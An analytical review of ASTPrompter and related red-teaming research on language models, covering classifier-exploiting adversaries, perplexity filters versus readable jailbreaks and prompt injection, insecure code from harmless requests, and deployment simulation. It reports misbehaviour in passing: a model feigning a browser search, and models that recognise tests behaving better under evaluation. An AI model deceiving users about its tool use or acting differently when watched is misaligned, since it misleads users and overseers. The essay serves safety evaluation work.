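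The other possibility is that the column labels are reversed. Mistral would then be easy for any adversary to attack, and TinyLlama would resist them all. This would better fit Liu and colleagues' explanation of Mistral's results. They suspect that Mistral, unlike Llama, had no safety filtering in pretraining, and conclude that such measures are important. If the labels are right, Llama's safeguards gave it almost no protection, since its replies to Mistral's adversary scored 0.701 and Mistral's own scored 0.758. In that case, the lack of filtering might explain why Mistral attacks well, but the results wouldn't show that filtering helps a model resist attacks.

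The perplexities don't show whether the labels are reversed, because they are low whenever Qwen appears in either column. The scores for whole exchanges, which include the adversary's own words, give some support to the printed labels. They range from 0.80 to 0.82 for Mistral's adversary and all round to 0.06 for TinyLlama's. If the labels were reversed, Mistral's attacking text would score about 0.80 with Mistral's replies and 0.06 with TinyLlama's, which could happen only if the attacking text had almost no effect on Llama Guard's scores. Rerunning Mistral's adversary against TinyLlama would settle the question, because the score should be about 0.66 if the labels are right and 0.06 if they are reversed.

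### A classifier that both rewards and judges

Llama Guard both supplied the reward during training and scored the results. An adversary trained this way can learn to exploit Llama Guard's mistakes as well as to elicit unsafe text, and the success rate includes both. The fine-tuned model and the human-written prompts had no chance to adapt to Llama Guard. The January version has the same weakness, with Detoxify in both roles.

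A test of variety by Liu and colleagues suggests that the adversary did find a quirk. They generated 1,000 attacks from the same opening and measured how many word sequences each shared with the others, on a scale where 1 means near-duplicates. For pairs of words, untuned text scored 0.748 and the trained Llama adversary scored 0.957. The adversary's score dropped to 0.403 when they weakened Llama Guard's category for abuse of a code interpreter, a tool that lets a chatbot run programs. With that category at full strength, the adversary apparently kept producing one kind of text.

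That is a strange thing to learn from Reddit conversations, and it may mean that the 39.0 per cent is too high. The description of the main experiments doesn't mention weakening any category of Llama Guard 3. If the adversary in the main comparison trained against the full classifier, some of its successes may be repetitive text that few people would consider dangerous. The method can produce varied attacks when trained against the weakened classifier, but the variety test doesn't report how often those attacks succeed. Scoring the saved conversations with a second classifier, or having people read a few hundred of them, would give a better estimate of the real rate.

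Even a better classifier would process only the text, and Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that harm also depends on who is reading and in what setting. For example, a violent scene in a novel and a threat to a neighbour can contain the same sentence. The researchers also acknowledge that automatic classifiers of this kind have shown social biases.

### How much one seed can show

Reinforcement learning can give quite different results when only the random seed changes. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), which searched for prompt-injection attacks on safety-trained models, found an eightfold spread in outcomes between seeds and judged single-seed comparisons unreliable. Its search algorithm and targets differed from ASTPrompter's, so the eightfold figure doesn't apply directly, but the result shows that a fivefold advantage from one seed can be less reliable than it looks.

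The Llama adversary's mean unsafe score against Llama is 0.425 in ASTPrompter's main comparison but 0.227 in its transfer test. The perplexities also differ, at 3.67 and 3.17, so the two results may come from different perplexity weights or training runs. The lower score is still twice the fine-tuned model's 0.113 and more than three times untuned Llama's score. The evidence that ASTPrompter beats the baselines on Llama is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it beats them by.

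### Training GPT-2 on the attacks

Liu and colleagues also tried using the attacks to make a model safer. They collected text that a trained adversary and an untuned model generated from the same Reddit openings, then used DPO to train GPT-2 to prefer the untuned model's text. They tested the retrained GPT-2 by having the TinyLlama adversary attack it from two sets of harm-inducing prompts.

Hardy and colleagues report that the hardened model's replies were on average 45 per cent less unsafe. Their mean unsafety score fell from 0.082 to 0.046 (44 per cent) on one set and from 0.160 to 0.076 (53 per cent) on the other. For whole conversations, the score fell by only 15 and 12 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from the adversary's turns, which the hardening did nothing to make safer.

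The published paper calls these scores "unsafeness", but they are identical to the Detoxify scores in the January version, so they measure toxic language. They don't show whether the hardened model would avoid the politely worded harms that Llama Guard can flag.

ASTPrompter argues that probable attacks make especially useful training examples, but the experiment lacks the most important comparison for that argument, a second GPT-2 trained on improbable attacks. GPT-2 had no safety training, so almost any set of toxic counterexamples might have helped. The paper also doesn't report whether the hardened model still wrote good ordinary text.

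## Are likely prompts the right ones to test?

The main reason the GPT-2 version of ASTPrompter gave for preferring likely prompts was that they can turn up in normal use. The authors also guessed, without testing it, that likely attacks would be more useful for training a model not to produce toxic text. By November 2025, Hardy and colleagues had made that guess a second reason, saying that likely prompts make better negative examples (text that a model learns to avoid). They had also added a third reason, that likely prompts are harder to filter.

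The claim about negative examples concerns pre-training, the stage at which a base model learns from web text. ASTPrompter cites Thrush and colleagues, who found that models learn more effectively from low-perplexity text, and concludes that the best negative examples will also have low perplexity. This does not necessarily follow, because text that a model should learn to avoid may work differently from text it should learn to imitate. A simpler argument for the same conclusion is that if a model would almost never write a passage, making it even rarer hardly changes the model's behaviour. But the GPT-2 hardening experiment did not compare likely attacks with improbable ones, so neither argument has been properly tested.

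### An attacker can choose any prompt

A person who wants to misuse a model tries prompts until one works, then reuses it, no matter how rarely it would come up in ordinary conversation. Once someone posts the prompt online, other people can copy it, even if it looks like nonsense.

AST comes from work on systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where hazards like gusts of wind and slow pilots are mostly accidental, so it makes sense to fix the most probable failure first. But some users of a public chatbot deliberately look for weaknesses, and a perplexity penalty hides weaknesses they could exploit. Retraining an adversary without the penalty more than doubled the success rate.

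Worst-case research therefore searches for whatever prompts produce harm. Generally, a program varies a prompt, scores the reply for harm, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) started from published sets of harmful requests and refined them with tools that developers normally use to improve prompts for harmless tasks. A separate model rated the danger of each reply from 0 to 1, and the average for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, rose from 0.09 to 0.79. The researchers conclude that fixed test sets may understate the remaining risk.

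Fixed tests understate failures more for some models than for others. *CART* (2026) compared an adaptive search with a plain replay of its starting prompts and found that DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM models were especially sensitive to the search, while Claude was comparatively robust. So testers can't apply the same correction to every model's score on a fixed test.

Models can look less safe on new prompts even without an adaptive attacker. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), five widely used models that scored at least 93 per cent on a fixed safety leaderboard refused fewer than 70 per cent of newly generated unsafe prompts. Some of the disagreement in the rankings arose because the leaderboard averaged tests of refusal with tests of content moderation. The rankings became stable when the researchers separated the two.

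Hardy and colleagues accept that searching without regard to perplexity may be useful for finding worst-case attacks on models after post-training, the stage that includes instruction and safety tuning. Their own case for testing likely prompts is based on pre-trained models. This is a fair division, but it means their case doesn't cover the chat assistants that most people use.

Worst-case search can't show how often a failure occurs in use. *CART* warns that the share of its tests devoted to a weakness doesn't estimate how common that weakness is in the real world. A developer who knows of a hundred failures but has time to fix only ten still needs some idea of which ones users will encounter.

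### What a perplexity filter catches

A filter that takes little compute can detect an attacker's nonsense prompts. A perplexity filter uses a language model to score how unlikely each prompt's text is, and blocks prompts that score above a threshold. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately, so it can also catch a burst of gibberish inside a long request.

Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens with a log perplexity of 3, followed by 10 strange ones with a log perplexity of 9. The whole prompt averages 3.6 and passes a filter with a threshold of 5. A windowed filter that averages only the last ten tokens gets 9 and blocks the prompt.

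*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that it was hard to make the prompts from a leading automated attack of the time both effective and probable. The researchers rewarded the attack for low perplexity and raised the reward's weight as far as they could before the attack stopped working. Its prompts then nearly always got past the plain filter, but only 20 per cent got past the windowed one.

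Later attacks read like ordinary language. In *AdvPrompter* (2025), Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues trained a model to write human-readable additions to a harmful request, partly because earlier automated attacks were often meaningless. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested defences against malicious instructions hidden in emails that Gemini retrieves. They report that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text, but poorly against a readable one. They also warn of false alarms, since code, web addresses and mathematics can all have high perplexity.

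Likely prompts are harder to filter, as ASTPrompter argues, but once an attack is about as likely as human writing, making it likelier gains little against a filter based on likelihood. A usable filter has to accept prompts that people write, and in the Llama comparison the human-written prompts were about as probable as AdvPrompter's and less probable than ASTPrompter's. A threshold loose enough for nearly all the human prompts would probably admit most of the prompts from both methods too.

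### Likely for the model or likely for a person

The same comparison shows why the claim about benign use is the hardest to settle. The defender assigned lower probability to people's prompts than to text it generated itself. The sampling settings explain some of that gap, but the underlying difficulty remains that ASTPrompter has no record of what people write.

In the ACAS X tests, the probabilities came from a model of real air traffic, built separately from the software under test. ASTPrompter takes them from the defender. The difference matters as soon as one asks how many failures a chatbot will produce. Over $N$ conversations, the expected number is

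$$N\sum_x p_{\text{user}}(x)\,p_{\text{fail}}(x),$$

where $p_{\text{user}}(x)$ is the chance that a user types prompt $x$ and $p_{\text{fail}}(x)$ is the chance that the reply is harmful. To read ASTPrompter's results as a guide to everyday risk, one has to put the defender's probability in the place of $p_{\text{user}}$.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can go wrong. The defender assigns prompt A a high probability, but users type it in only one conversation in ten million, and it causes a failure half the time. Prompt B is full of misspellings, so the defender assigns it a low probability, but users type it in one conversation in 10,000, and it causes a failure one time in a hundred. Over 100 million conversations, A causes 5 failures and B causes 100. A search guided by the defender's probabilities would favour A.

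The substitution works for a base model that continues its own text. If a model writes a long story without intervention, its own probabilities determine what comes next, so they are exact and therefore better than any traffic model. Even here, "likely" has to describe a kind of passage rather than one exact passage. At ASTPrompter's mean log perplexity of 3.67, a 40-token passage has a probability of about 1 in $10^{64}$. For ordinary text from untuned Llama, at 3.07, the probability is about 1 in $10^{53}$. Neither passage will recur word for word. A large family of similar passages can recur, but the probability of one member doesn't determine the family's size.

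Chat assistants answer people, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) gives direct evidence that models imitate people badly. It used Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, to compare real users' messages with imitations. The real messages received an average score of 90 per cent, which measures confidence that a text is not AI-generated. Messages from assistant models told to play the user scored 0 to 3 per cent, and those from models trained specifically to write the user's side scored 77 to 81 per cent.

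That study measured style, so it doesn't show whether the two kinds of message provoke different failures. ASTPrompter's base models may also write more like people than a polished assistant does. Still, the study suggests that a model trained on users' messages could supply $p_{\text{user}}$, filling the role that the radar data filled for aircraft.

A prompt can have low perplexity and still make no sense. *FLRT* (2024) found that searching for low perplexity can produce text that is probable under the target model but nonsensical to a human reader. One such attack had a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama 2 7B, while ASTPrompter's mean log perplexity of 3.67 corresponds to about 39 under Llama 3.1 8B. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. ASTPrompter has some protection against this problem because its training keeps the adversary close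 to an ordinary base model. Scoring the prompts with a second model would be a useful check, since *FLRT* found that such text is rarely probable under two or three models at once.

Likely prompts can also be toxic, and the adversaries often wrote toxic text themselves. The GPT-2 version of the ASTPrompter paper suggests penalising the adversary for its own toxicity. It calls harmless prompts that lead to toxic replies especially important to study because they are harder to detect. The argument from benign use also depends most on these prompts.

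The ASTPrompter paper leaves instruction-tuned models to future work. Instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to write the assistant's turns, so its probabilities for the user's next message may be a worse guide to what people type than a base model's.

### SecureForge and insecure code from harmless requests

Liu's later work takes up both gaps. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-tuned models on coding requests with no harmful intent. It looked for security flaws in the models' code, such as a database query that an outsider could hijack. The user gets a working program and may never notice the flaw. Duncan Eddy and Mykel Kochenderfer, who worked on ASTPrompter, are also among the eight authors.

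The team began with the 25 most important entries in a public catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the MITRE Corporation. A language model turned each entry into realistic Python tasks and removed any mention of attacks or vulnerabilities. The model under test then wrote code for each task, and the team scanned it with Semgrep, a program that checks code for known dangerous patterns without running it. For each weakness, the team kept 20 tasks that had led to flawed code, 500 in all, and set half aside for evaluation.

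They tested ten models, from the small open CodeLlama 7B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the 250 evaluation prompts, models produced verifiable vulnerabilities 23 per cent of the time on average, even when the instructions asked for secure code and named the relevant weaknesses. In 12.7 per cent of cases, the code was vulnerable and passed its functional tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have shipped it.

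The researchers kept requests that had already led to insecure code, as the newsletter article *Custom Prompts for Safer Code* also explains, so the 23 per cent is not the rate for everyday coding. Einstein and colleagues call their results a lower bound because Python rules out some kinds of bug that other languages allow, but their selection of prompts raises the figure. Their analysis of 203 tasks from real sessions with coding agents is a better guide to ordinary work. Of those tasks, 22 (11 per cent) added at least one new flaw to the user's code.

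One comparison supports testing harmless prompts. The team gave models both the cleaned-up tasks and unfiltered versions generated directly from the weakness descriptions, and the harmless wording led to vulnerable code more often. They suggest that safety training has taught models to be careful around malicious requests but not to avoid accidental harm. A search limited to hostile prompts would miss much of this harm.

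#### Where the likelihood went

Einstein and colleagues describe their approach as "likelihood-informed" and say that it builds on ASTPrompter. They don't mention AST. Their method doesn't train an adversary or look for the single most probable failure. It tries to sample from the whole range of failing prompts, giving each prompt the weight

$$p_{\text{fail}}(x)\,p_{\text{user}}(x).$$

This is the same product as in the expected number of failures, and it includes the term that ASTPrompter lacks. To sample from it, a language model rewrites a task into a related one, and the program decides whether to move to the new version by comparing the two weights. The researchers had no data for $p_{\text{user}}$, however, so they assumed that all fluent prompts are equally likely. The term then cancels, and the chance of accepting a rewrite $x'$ of prompt $x$ becomes

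$$\min\left(1,\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(x')}{p_{\text{fail}}(x)}\right).$$

If the old task produces flaws 40 per cent of the time and the new one 30 per cent, the program accepts the new one three times in four. It gives no advantage to a task that thousands of developers request every day over one that nobody has ever requested. SecureForge improves on ASTPrompter by using prompts that a person could plausibly type, but it can't rank them by how often people type them.

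#### Repairing the system prompt

The team used the 80,000 tasks from the rewriting to improve each model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's request. An optimiser tried a system prompt, collected Semgrep's reports on the resulting code, had GPT-5.4 propose a revision, and repeated. The method doesn't change the models' weights, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can use but not retrain. A search cost about $150 on average.

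The optimised prompts cut vulnerabilities by up to 48 per cent, and the code passed its tests about as often as before. According to *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, the average flaw rate among programs that passed their tests fell from 20.1 to 11.8 per cent, and GPT-5.4's fell from 15.8 to 10.1 per cent. On the real coding tasks, which were not used to optimise the prompts, the share of programs that were both secure and functional rose by up to 13.5 per cent.

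Semgrep both guided the optimiser and evaluated the results, much as Llama Guard did in ASTPrompter, so some of the gain could come from avoiding the patterns that Semgrep recognises. Code injection and missing authentication were exceptions to the general improvement. The authors suspect that authentication depends on design decisions that a single file can't capture. They tested only Python and single requests, whereas a coding agent may take many steps on an existing project.

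### Counting failures in real conversations

A company that runs a chatbot has the user data that the Stanford researchers lacked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deception about the use of tools. Because the prompts are a random sample of eligible real ones, each kind of request appears roughly as often as it does among them, and the method needs no formula for $p_{\text{user}}$.

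The team compared this with OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. When the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time. The usual tests were right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. This is the best evidence that a test built from known failures can be a poor guide to ordinary use. It supports ASTPrompter's aim of testing likely prompts, though the probabilities in this comparison came from users.

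The simulation's estimates of the rates themselves were less reliable. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Across all categories, the estimates were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

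Realistic prompts were also harder to recognise as tests. A detector identified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations, and the simulated conversations scored close to the real ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so a prompt that looks like ordinary use can give a more accurate picture of how it normally behaves.

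Researchers outside OpenAI can do some of this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent data. They are still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, and for a project like SecureForge they would be better than assuming that all prompts are equally likely.

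Random sampling is weakest where a failure is both rare and catastrophic. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Chance can also determine whether a model's reply to a given request is harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to safety-tuned models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them when it replied once to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when it replied 10,000 times. Rewording a request with no intent to attack could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. People who make such requests are seeking harmful answers, but they can get them without a clever attack.

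Williams and colleagues suggest finding rare failures by sampling prompts that are more likely to cause them, then correcting for the bias. An adversary like ASTPrompter's could provide such a sample, because testers can calculate the probability $q(x)$ that it writes a given prompt $x$. If users write that prompt with probability $p_{\text{user}}(x)$, testers would weight a failure on it by $p_{\text{user}}(x)/q(x)$. For example, a failure on a prompt that the adversary writes 1,000 times as often as users do would count as one thousandth of a failure. This method would require a good model of users, and for long prompts the weights could vary so widely that a few would dominate the estimate.
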